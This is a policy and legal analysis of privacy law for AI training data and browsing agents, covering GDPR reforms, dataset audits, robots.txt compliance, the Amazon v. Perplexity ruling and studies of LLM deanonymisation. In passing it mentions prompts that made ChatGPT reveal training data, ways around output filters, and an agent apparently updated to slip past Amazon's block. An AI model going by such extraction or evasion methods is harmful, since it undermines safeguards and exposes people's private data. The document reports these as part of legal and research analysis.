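The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (December 4, 2026) concerns several companies' plans to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read after users connected their accounts. The regulator told the companies that this would violate the GDPR, and they agreed not to do it. Some also made commitments on sensitive data. Together with the Meta case, the statement suggests that the regulator will accept training on public posts with safeguards but not on private messages, even if one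 person in the conversation has given an agent access.

Italy's regulator was the first to act against a major chatbot. It temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly because the company had trained the system on personal data without first identifying a legal basis. It also found fault with OpenAI's transparency and age checks. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

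Britain's regulator has mostly sought voluntary changes. On October 8, 2026, it announced commitments from the largest developers and published what it expects of them. Jameson writes in *Mind the gap* that the regulator's approach broadly matches the EDPB's but differs on documentation and sensitive data.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It included a new Article 88c of the GDPR, under which companies could generally rely on legitimate interests as the legal basis for developing and operating AI. A separate amendment would have created an exception for sensitive data. According to a Council of the EU paper, the exception would apply only if a company did not aim to process such data but some remained despite its safeguards.

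In the Council, the member states first rejected the article and then revived it. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported their opposition in a compromise text of April 15, 2026. By June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the remainder of the Commission's reforms had largely moved into explanatory passages and future EDPB guidance. But the Council's position, announced on October 21 in its *Digital rulebook* (2026), restored the legal basis as Article 88bis.

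*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Council's text would let companies process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent, but they would still have to weigh those interests against people's rights. The text would allow sensitive data in the training data only as an incidental remnant. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The EDPB's draft requires similar measures, and Slaughter and May suggest that regulators could use the draft as a reference point for the new exception.

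The Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. But under another new article, data with names replaced by codes would not count as personal for a recipient who could not identify the people. A developer could therefore buy some coded datasets without taking on duties to the people in them.

In noyb's *AI* (2026), Max Schrems calls the plan a "digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail, and that the safeguards in the text only repeat existing duties. The claim that companies' interests would automatically prevail is too strong if the balancing test survives, as Cornelißen reports it does. But a developer could still argue that legislators had already decided the balance usually favours AI, and a regulator might hesitate to disagree.

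noyb's second point is more persuasive. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object to AI training. The Council's text refers only to the ordinary right in Article 21, which generally depends on a person's particular situation. A woman who simply does not want her old posts in a model would have had a clear right under the Commission's version but might not under the Council's.

Some governments object to singling out AI. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia thought the proposed article would abandon the GDPR's technology-neutral approach, while Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify their use of real data. Supporters answer that developers already rely on legitimate interests and need certainty. An explicit article would provide some certainty but leave the hardest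 questions open, such as how much filtering is enough.

None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb lists Germany as supporting it. Germany had also proposed exempting some companies from the GDPR altogether, so its objections do not show that it wanted stricter rules on AI. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and the final negotiations can begin only after that. Its two lead negotiators have more than 1,500 amendments to consider and disagree sharply. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla, a conservative, wants "a real deregulation agenda".

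### The same scrape in the United States

If a developer's crawler copies a public blog post by a woman in Fresno, the developer probably has no obligations to her under California's privacy act, which exempts publicly available information. Unlike a blogger in Lyon, she has no right to object to the post's use in training or to request its deletion from the dataset. AB 1008 did not change this, and most other state privacy acts have similar exemptions.

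The exemption may not cover everything in a crawl, which can include leaked records and posts copied from private accounts. It is unsettled whether a developer can reasonably believe that such pages were lawfully public if nobody on its staff has read them.

The definition also weakens a newer California transparency law. AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information as the privacy act defines it. A developer that trained only on lawfully public pages could therefore report that its data contains none, even if the pages named millions of people. Under the EDPB's draft, the same developer would have to publish a notice because those people were in the data.

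Americans have tried to fill the gap with class actions, so far with little success. In June 2023 a group of anonymous plaintiffs sued OpenAI and Microsoft in California for taking personal information from across the internet to train ChatGPT. They withdrew the case that September. Another group brought similar claims in *Cousart v. OpenAI*, and in May 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed their complaint. He found it so long and so full of general warnings about AI that he could not tell what the plaintiffs claimed had happened to them.

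A parallel case against Google proceeded similarly. A judge dismissed the complaint in June 2024 and allowed the plaintiffs to file a shorter one, which dropped the privacy claims and kept the copyright claims. The courts in these cases did not decide whether scraping personal data for training is lawful.

Even a better-drafted complaint for intrusion under California law would generally have to show that the plaintiff reasonably expected privacy and that the intrusion was highly offensive. A reasonable expectation of privacy is hard to show for a post she left open to everyone. The general claim against Clearview had the same weakness, but the Illinois plaintiffs had a stronger case because their state has a statute on face scans. No comparable American statute covers the text of an open web page, so someone whose blog ends up in a training set may have a better claim as its author than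 as the person it describes.

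## Which boundary should govern model training

Lawmakers who wanted a single rule for training on public web pages could draw the line in at least five places. They could let developers use any page that people can read without a login or other access barrier, or only what people chose to publish about themselves. They could base the rule on what people would reasonably expect to happen to information, given where it appeared and why. They could let websites refuse AI crawlers through a machine-readable signal. Or they could leave collection unrestricted and regulate what a finished model reveals.

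### What a web-scale training set contains

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audits DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. The dataset's curators found the images through Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web, using snapshots from 2014 to 2022. They released a table of captions and image addresses, so users must download the images from the original websites. People have downloaded the DataComp datasets more than two million times.

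The researchers examined a random 0.1% of CommonPool in April 2025. They used software to flag personal information in captions and in text inside images, then checked many of the matches by hand. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences, birth certificates and 805 legible résumés that did not look fake. They matched 168 of the résumés to real people by finding at least three of the same details on a LinkedIn profile or in the news. From this they estimated that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés that could be matched in the same way, which is probably too low because their keyword search missed some.

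CommonPool's download software blurs faces by default, but only those the curators' face detector found. In 100,000 random samples, the researchers confirmed 854 images of human faces where the detector had found none. That implies at least 100 million such images in the full dataset, though most of the faces were small and would be hard to recognise.

Filters for text have gaps too. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model, describes FineWeb-2, a collection of about 5 billion web documents. FineWeb-2's makers anonymised email addresses and public IP addresses, but names and phone numbers may remain. Partial cleaning may even backfire, since Hong and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model can memorise the personal information a filter leaves behind.

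The audit shows that a developer cannot assume open pages contain only what people meant to publish, though it does not show that a model trained on CommonPool would reveal anything the audit found.

### Open access

The Electronic Frontier Foundation has described scraping as automated browsing that records only what a human visitor could copy by hand. On this view, a developer may train a model on any page that a person may read and learn from.

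Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog (2025), in *The Great Scrape*, reject open access, but they also present many of the best arguments for it. Search engines depend on scraping, and journalists and researchers need it to investigate uncooperative companies. A ban on scraping would also protect the largest companies from competition. Amazon, for example, has announced plans to train AI on its users' data, and a start-up has no such data. If scraping were legal in the United States but not in Europe, models would learn much more about Americans than about Europeans.

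A defender of open access could add that people in the news can't veto what readers learn about them. A rule that let them veto what AI models learn about them would help a corrupt official as much as a private citizen.

An open-access boundary takes no data away from developers, and it is easy to enforce because a regulator only has to check whether a developer bypassed an access restriction. Solove and Hartzog's main reply is that scraping differs in kind from reading, because nobody could have assembled Clearview's face database by hand. This argument is persuasive for a tool that finds individuals, but less so for a language model that may retain nothing from most of the pages it was trained on.

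### What people chose to publish

Colorado's privacy act comes close to exempting only what people chose to publish, and the EU's highest court applies a stricter version of that test to sensitive data. The argument for this boundary is that people can weigh the consequences before they publish something about themselves, but not before someone else does. For example, a child did not choose to publish the image in CommonPool that showed them unconscious in a hospital bed, with a caption giving their full name and medical condition.

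It is difficult to find out who published what. Of the 168 résumés that Hong and colleagues matched to real people, 134 came from three domains that host images for Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare, where other people can easily repost a document. The researchers traced one military record containing a Social Security number to a social media account in the same person's name. CommonPool had taken the image from a different site, so that copy would have remained even if the account's owner had deleted the original.

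This boundary would also exclude a great deal of useful text from training. Newspapers, biographies and histories of recent events are full of facts that their subjects did not publish. Lawmakers would therefore need an exception for matters of public concern, which developers would have to apply to billions of pages. Large platforms could follow the rule more easily than scrapers could, because they know which account posted each item and with what privacy settings.

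### What people could expect

Xiao argues in *Bad Bots* that people keep strong privacy interests in what they post publicly, because they post it in an environment of obscurity and trust. Like Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, this boundary depends on the source of the information and the purpose of the use. The CommonPool dataset includes a photograph from a news article about a high school student at a queer event. The student gave an interview and supplied the picture, so the photograph would pass a test based on the person's own choice. But agreeing to appear in a news story does not imply consent to be included in a dataset that strangers can search for gay teenagers.

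Solove and Hartzog offer some evidence about what people expect. In some studies, participants who wanted to share data on social media were still reluctant to let others download or modify it. The popularity of delete buttons also suggests that people see even public posts as temporary.

Expectations are a poor basis for a rule if companies can change them with an announcement. They are also hard to judge one page at a time, so regulators could apply the test to types of source instead, as the EDPB's draft guidelines partly do. Developers might have to leave out patient forums, address directories and sites for children, but could keep newspapers, encyclopedias and official reports. They would lose some medical and conversational text and would still need lawyers for doubtful cases, which would burden a small company more than Google.

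Solove and Hartzog would replace all of this with a public-interest test. Developers could scrape personal data on a large scale only if they could show that the benefits to society outweighed the risks and at least matched what the developer gained. Greater convenience at work would not be enough. The test takes account of research and journalism better than a test of individual expectations does, and they suggest explicit exemptions for both. Its weakness is that someone has to decide whether a general-purpose chatbot is in the public interest before anyone knows how people will use it. Solove and Hartzog accept that the test would be difficult to create. It would also give officials considerable power over who may gather information.

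### What websites refuse

European copyright law lets developers mine works they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has objected "by machine-readable means". The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect those objections. A similar rule for personal data would be easy to automate. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers follow robots.txt, and they tested how doing so affects model performance.

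Researchers removed every document from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, that came from sites refusing AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the training text by 8%. They then trained one model on the full collection and another on the reduced one. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on less text averaged 42.8%, against 42.5% for the other. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well made almost no difference.

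Medicine was an exception. When the researchers added the refused medical pages late in training, a model's score on one set of biomedical questions rose from 61.4% to 63.0%. Their models had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that leading companies build.

The loss was probably small because few websites refuse AI training and other sites republish the text of those that do. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million websites in five European countries in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. Refusals are much more common on popular sites. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found that 12.7% of top landing pages block AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% block all bots.

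Platforms and hosting companies, rather than website owners, make many of these refusals. Lawenda attributes 15% to 78% of opt-outs, depending on the country, to their default settings. Between August and September 2026, the online shop platform Shoptet began adding a line to its customers' robots.txt files that allows search but refuses AI training. About 60% of its Czech shops now have the line. When owners have to turn on a refusal themselves, at most 2.1% of a provider's sites have one. The people described on a page usually have no say in the decision.

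The line Shoptet uses comes from Content Signals, a format the internet company Cloudflare introduced in 2025. *terms.txt* (2026) reports Cloudflare's view that, without such a format, small sites have to choose between allowing AI training and becoming hard to find. The format could help these sites, but only if crawlers obey it.

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether bots obey robots.txt by changing the file on a university website every two weeks. When the file banned most bots from every page, OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot requested only that file. ByteDance's Bytespider ignored the ban in 97% of its requests, and so did nearly all headless browsers, which run without a display and are popular with scrapers. But under a partial ban, only about 30% of GPTBot's requests were for pages it was allowed to read. Some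 bots use another bot's name, so a company may get the blame for a crawler it does not run.

TollBit, a company that sells content licences, estimated that 30% of scrapes by AI bots in the last quarter of 2025 bypassed robots.txt, according to Digiday. That figure covers all AI bots, not just those that collect training data. A regulator could check well-known crawlers fairly easily from server logs, but anonymous ones would be much harder to catch.

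Refusals also change the mix of material left for training. Lawenda reports that in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. If refusal leads to paid licences, the largest companies will be best able to afford them.

### What the model reveals

The Library Copyright Alliance, which represents American libraries, argues that training on copyrighted works is generally fair use, but that a model's output can infringe if it is too similar to a work in the training data. Lawmakers could treat personal data the same way. Most people suffer no obvious harm when a computer processes their blog along with billions of other pages, but they may be harmed if a stranger can get their home address from a model. A rule on outputs would leave developers all their data and let small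 companies compete. It also fits the finding, summarised in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), that models memorise some, but far from all, of their training data.

Enforcing the rule would require a good test of what a model can reveal. In the standard test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out that most earlier work counts only exact matches. This makes the test poorly suited to privacy, because a model can disclose someone's illness without repeating a sentence from the training data.

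The test can also find memorisation where there is none. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports that the model Llama 2 reproduced both a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. The model could not have memorised the later remark, so the words must have been predictable. Testers therefore need to compare their results with text that the model has never seen. The distinction between memorisation and prediction matters less for privacy than for copyright, since a correct guess about someone's health can hurt them as much as a memorised fact.

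Developers can filter outputs, but people have found ways around such safeguards. Simple repetitive prompts once made ChatGPT produce passages of its training data. Developers can also try unlearning, which alters a trained model to remove the effect of particular data. Unlearning is hard to verify, because a model that stops giving a woman's address for some prompts may still give it for others.

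The rule has two larger gaps. It does not cover the dataset, which other people can copy and search even if no model reveals anything from it. It also needs a separate standard for which outputs are improper. A model should be able to report a minister's fraud conviction but not a neighbour's cancer, though both facts may be in its training data.

### Three difficult cases

The table shows how each boundary deals with three kinds of information that cause trouble for privacy law.

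| Boundary | Fact posted by someone else | Page deleted after the crawl | Harmless facts that are revealing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The person's own choice | Works if the developer can tell who posted it | Fails, unless the choice must last until training | Fails |
| Reasonable expectation | Works for types of source known to be risky | Works if developers check again before training | Works in principle, but hard to apply |
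| The website's refusal | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Rule on outputs | Protects against the model, not the dataset | Protects against the model, not the dataset | Works only for combinations that testers think of |

Deleted pages are common. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample, 21.4% of the image links no longer worked, though all had worked two years earlier. The captions were still in the table, and anyone who downloaded the dataset earlier may still have the images. Many of the links had broken, but in 19% of the failures the website refused access.

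A robots.txt rule does not help with deletion, because removing one page leaves the site's file unchanged. It can help when a whole site starts refusing crawlers after its pages have been collected. The developers of the open language model *Apertus* (2025) applied newer refusals to pages that others had already collected. Developers could similarly check for missing pages before each training run, but they would lose some harmless text from abandoned websites and miss copies on other sites. When Fan and colleagues removed the sites that refused crawlers, for instance, the share of documents containing a passage that matched the *New York Times* fell only from 0.35% to 0.27%.

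Combinations of facts are harder to govern. A photograph of a garden is harmless, and the photographer's name usually is too, but image files can also contain hidden location data. Hong and colleagues checked 5,000 images with location tags and found that 28.6% gave precise coordinates, and about 6% of those also gave a full name. Someone could use such a file to work out where the photographer lives. The photographer may have chosen to post the picture on an open page of a site that allows crawlers, so every boundary except reasonable expectation would let a developer train on it. Stripping location data from images would prevent this problem, but no rule about single pages can prevent a language model from combining facts from separate pages when a user asks about someone.

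Reasonable expectation is therefore the best rule for what developers collect, provided that regulators publish a list of source types to exclude. A small developer could follow such a list without assessing every page, and researchers and journalists could be exempt. Developers should also respect websites' refusals, since early evidence suggests that doing so does them little harm, but the absence of a refusal should not count as permission from the people a site describes. An output rule is still necessary for information that gets through, especially combinations of it, and should cover what a model infers about private individuals as well as what it memorizes.

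## AI agents that browse for a user

An AI agent opens a page to carry out a user's request, such as reordering printer ink, and often works inside the user's account, whereas developers copy pages for training long before anyone asks a question about them. Amazon sued Perplexity over browsing by AI agents in November 2025, and the case produced the first federal appeals court ruling on how computer access law applies to them.

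### How Comet shopped on Amazon

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent, which the courts called the Assistant. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, describes how the Assistant finds something on Amazon for a user. The browser loads a page from Amazon's servers. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which reply with an instruction for the next step, and the Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser. In the Ninth Circuit's description, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

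If the user is logged in, the Assistant can also buy the item. Perplexity said that login details stay on the user's device, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). But the screenshots do reach Perplexity's servers, and a screenshot of an account page may show the user's address and past orders.

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents could not use the store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant its own user-agent string, a label that software sends with each page request. A separate string would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

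PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarises the complaint. Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and alleges that Perplexity got past it within 24 hours by releasing an update. In a letter on October 31, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's Comet gave Amazon customers worse service, for example by not offering to add a product to a delivery already on its way. It also argued that disguising the agent interfered with Amazon's security work. Amazon sued four days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law.

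### The March injunction

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, though she thought it was a close question. She relied on *Power Ventures*, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In that case, users' consent no longer authorised a service to enter their Facebook accounts once Facebook had told it to stop. By the same reasoning, it did not matter that Amazon's customers had invited the Assistant into their accounts.

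The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and from creating accounts for that purpose. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reported that it also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained. Chesney delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could ask the Ninth Circuit to intervene. The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

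### "A tool, not a person"

Perplexity argued on appeal that it no more visits Amazon than Apple does when someone shops with Apple's Safari browser, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*. Amazon had argued in the trial court that the agent existed on Perplexity's system and sent and received the traffic, even if it passed through a user's computer (MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025)). Judge Eric Tung said at the hearing that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy," according to a report carried by Stockopedia. He suggested another analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in.

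The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on August 4, 2026. Judge Milan Smith, writing for the three judges, applied the Supreme Court's definition of "access" in *Van Buren*, which is entering a computer system or part of one. He found that Perplexity's own servers had not entered Amazon's. He also decided that Perplexity had not entered by using the Assistant as its tool, because the user had entered with the Assistant's help. The Assistant itself could not be responsible because the act punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access, and the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

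Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal law in favour of the accused. If Perplexity was illegally accessing Amazon's computers, its users might be guilty of helping it. He doubted that Congress had meant to make criminals of people who shop with an AI browser.

Smith had to explain why *Power Ventures* did not control the result. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) notes that the earlier judges focused on authorisation and largely assumed that Power had accessed Facebook's servers. Power had also caused messages to go out on Facebook directly, whereas the Assistant's traffic passed through the user's machine. Smith found some support in *BrandTotal*, where a trial judge decided that one of BrandTotal's browser extensions did not access Meta's servers because it only collected data that Meta had already sent to users, though he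 acknowledged that the Assistant did more than that.

Calling the Assistant a tool is correct but settles little, because it does not establish whose tool it is. "Whoever" includes companies, and both the user and Perplexity were directing the Assistant, since the user chose the task and Perplexity's servers determined the steps. Perplexity's comparison to Safari understates the company's role, because Safari does not select which button to click. The result therefore depends mainly on the route the traffic took. Engineers can apply that test, but the same task could lead to a different result if the browser ran on Perplexity's servers instead of the user's laptop.

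The law professor Eric Goldman raises a similar difficulty in comments published in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). He recalls a copyright case in which a court held that customers of a remote video recording service made the recordings themselves because they pressed the button. He also recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied ticket-buying software to brokers. The facts are murky, but as he understands them, RMG also relayed the brokers' requests through its own internet addresses to avoid blocks. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at how much a provider does for its users and to draw a line somewhere, though nobody yet knows where. If Perplexity did rewrite Comet within a day to get past Amazon's barrier, that would be a good reason to treat it more like RMG.

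The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the judges considered a worse shopping experience an abstract injury, and thought users would blame the Assistant for it because they had chosen to use the Assistant. Amazon's evidence of security risks was limited. The judges added that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

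### What Amazon can still do

Smith wrote that the court was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The holding covers only the meaning of access in the two computer crime laws, on the evidence so far. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, or whether a customer's consent can authorise an agent after the website has refused it. *Power Ventures* is still good law on consent. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that a provider might still fall within the CFAA if its agent has more autonomy or if the provider connects directly to the website.

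A footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". A contract binds those who agree to it, so the terms bind Amazon's customers, but Perplexity does not accept them merely because a customer uses Comet. To hold Perplexity liable, Amazon would have to show that the company itself had agreed to the terms, or bring a different claim, such as interference with Amazon's contracts with its customers. Otherwise, Amazon could close its customers' accounts, but its legal claims would mostly be against those customers, and few retailers would want to bring them.

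Amazon asked for a rehearing on August 18. It argued that the decision weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The Ninth Circuit refused on September 10 (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

Back in the trial court, Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies more on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. If the statement concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, the accusation could matter a great deal, because the appeal depended on those details.

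The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Muse's users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Meta had declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that it keeps such details in secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them.

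### Pages open to one person

A customer can view her own order history, but it is not publicly available under any of the definitions compared earlier. Computer access law treats her account as a system that requires permission, which she has. Privacy statutes have no corresponding category. Their test is whether the general public can see the information, and an agent logged into an account reads material that only the account holder or her friends can see.

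The order history mostly concerns the woman herself, so she can decide to share it with her agent's provider. But if she asks the agent to summarise what her friends have been doing on social media, it will read posts that they limited to people they know, perhaps including one about an illness. Her friends did not choose to show those posts to an AI company. Under California's privacy act, such a post should not count as publicly available when it reaches the provider, because the friend restricted it to a specific audience.

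An agent can combine open web pages, each of which may be public under every definition, into a file that nobody could have found in one place. Practical obscurity depended on how long a search would take, and an agent can do much of that work in minutes for a user with no special skill. California's deletion platform offers little help because an agent doesn't need a stored profile and can build one from open pages whenever someone asks.

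### Putting names to anonymous writing

Agents can also identify people who tried to stay anonymous online. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could match accounts belonging to the same person, such as an account on the technology forum Hacker News and a LinkedIn profile. The models found up to 68% of the true matches when 90% of the matches they proposed had to be correct, while the best method without a language model found almost none. In a separate test, an agent with full web access identified forum users and some of the people in interviews that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details.

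Tianshi Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used the same interviews. With widely available models that had web search, Li linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. This revealed the works' authors and, in some cases, which author had given the interview.

These results do not show that an agent can identify every anonymous person. Lermen and colleagues needed people whose identities they already knew so that they could check their answers, and for the LinkedIn test they used forum members who had mentioned their LinkedIn profiles. Such people may be less careful than someone hiding from a violent relative. Scientists are also unusually easy to trace, because they describe work published under their own names. Li's sample was small, and the attempt failed for three-quarters of the interviews.

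Agents can also match accounts incorrectly. If one in ten proposed matches is wrong, a user who can't check them may attach a stranger's name to an abusive account or a confession of drug use. A definition of publicly available information doesn't prevent this, because both accounts were already public and only the false link between them is new.

### Who is responsible under European law

The Ninth Circuit had to decide which one of two parties had entered a computer. Under European data protection law, any party that determines the purposes and means of using personal data is a controller, and there can be more than one. Controllers owe the duties of notice, access and erasure. A processor handles data on a controller's instructions and has fewer duties.

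When a company gives its staff an agent to research sales prospects, the company sets the purpose and is normally the controller. The agent's provider is the company's processor as long as it uses the data only for that job. If the provider also keeps the data to train its own models, it becomes a controller for the training.

The law is less clear when the user is a private individual. The household exemption probably covers a man who asks an agent about his new neighbour, but not the agent's provider. The provider is better seen as a controller, at least for what it decides itself, such as how long it stores screenshots and whether it adds them to a profile of the user. It could instead be called the man's processor, but it would then be following the instructions of someone with no duties under the regulation. The provider may also be a joint controller for the search if its software chooses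 the sources and decides which facts about the neighbour are relevant. The EU's highest court ruled in *Fashion ID* (2019) that a website with an embedded Facebook button shared responsibility with Facebook for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did afterwards. A court could divide responsibility for an agent's work in a similar way.

In its 2014 ruling on Google, the same court treated the search engine as a controller partly because searching for a name gives a structured overview of that person's life. An agent that writes a report on someone gives a more thorough overview. Perplexity may therefore be fully responsible in Europe for the screenshots it receives, even if American law does not consider its servers to have accessed Amazon's computers.

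### Identifying agents to websites

Amazon objects to both Comet and Muse partly because it cannot tell them from customers. The simplest remedy would be a distinctive user-agent string, but any program can send any string. Under Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, an agent's operator would sign its requests with a secret cryptographic key. The website could then check the signature against the operator's published public key.

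Signing requests is straightforward when an agent runs on its provider's servers. It is harder for a browser like Comet, which sends requests from the user's computer, where someone could copy the key. Developers must therefore choose between the design that best protects them under the Ninth Circuit's ruling and one that is easier to authenticate.

Even a website that welcomes agents benefits when they identify themselves. If an agent orders forty kettles instead of four, the shop can tell what kind of mistake it was and whom to contact. If a thief uses an agent to test stolen passwords, the agent's provider can stop the account. For these purposes, the website needs to know which company runs the agent, but it doesn't need to know more about the user than her login already provides.

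A website can block agents that identify themselves. Amazon's terms bar even these agents from customers' accounts, so Perplexity had little reason to identify Comet as an agent. A website might also show higher prices to people who use agents. A duty to identify agents will work only if agents that comply are not automatically blocked, and lawmakers would need to limit the grounds on which a website could refuse an agent acting for one of its own customers.

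### Four possible boundaries

The simplest rule is that an agent may open whatever its user may open. Perplexity has argued for this on grounds of personal freedom, writing that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor" (quoted by CX Dive). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) filed a brief supporting Perplexity and maintains that users, rather than Perplexity, operate the tool (EFF). The argument is especially strong for people who are blind or cannot use a mouse, because an agent may be their only practical way to shop. Its weakness is that users can consent to share only their own information, but their permissions also let them read friends' posts and look up anyone on the open web.

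Platforms would prefer a boundary based on the website's consent. Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which in her view should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also told the Ninth Circuit that website owners are best placed to guard against agents that go wrong. Website owners do see attacks that no individual customer can, and they bear the cost of returns and fraud.

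But a website may refuse AI agents for reasons that have little to do with safety. Perplexity says that Amazon wants shoppers to see its advertisements and sponsored results. Amazon also has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and has tested a feature that buys products from other companies' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. In August 2025, Amazon changed its robots.txt file to restrict AI bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. Commenting on the case, Goldman fairly observes that server operators need legal backing to fend off hostile visitors, but will claim more of it than they need.

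Neither of these boundaries protects the people an agent reads about. Privacy advocates who follow Solove's argument about obscurity could instead support a rule against compiling profiles of third parties. An agent could still look up a single fact, such as who owns a house, but its provider would have to stop it from combining a private person's address, routine, relatives and anonymous accounts into one file.

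Such a rule would be difficult to write because journalists, lawyers, genealogists and people deciding whether to trust a stranger with their savings all compile files on people. In the United States, the provider could argue that the file is speech made from lawful public sources. Enforcement would also require the provider to monitor what its users ask for, which would intrude on their privacy, and a determined user could split the job into innocent-looking questions. The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates assembled facts by their use, but only for a short list of decisions.

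The remaining option is to limit what the provider may keep. A provider could use a screenshot to finish the user's task, but would have to delete it soon afterward and could not use it for advertising, training or other customers' requests. In its October letter, Amazon objected that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories. Perplexity's statement that passwords stay on the device does not fully answer this objection, because a company's terms may allow it to collect more than its software currently does.

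Developers can accept a retention limit more easily than a ban on tasks, since the agent keeps all its abilities. They would still object to a very short limit because they need records to investigate mistaken purchases and hacked accounts, and many users want an agent to remember details such as their shoe size. The limit could allow exceptions for these uses if the user can see and delete what the provider has stored. Under the intelligence agencies' definition of collection, a provider collects a screenshot as soon as it receives it, so the limit should cover everything that reaches its servers. Ireland's regulator has already persuaded several companies not to train on private messages that their agents can read.

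### Buying a kettle

For an ordinary purchase, the user's permissions are the right starting point. The account and money are hers, and no third party's secrets are involved, so giving the website a general veto over agents would not add to anyone's privacy. Amazon has an interest in preventing fraud and server overload, which it could protect by requiring agents to identify themselves and refusing those that demonstrably cause trouble. Amazon gave the Ninth Circuit weak evidence of harm, which suggests that it should have to prove an agent is causing trouble before refusing it.

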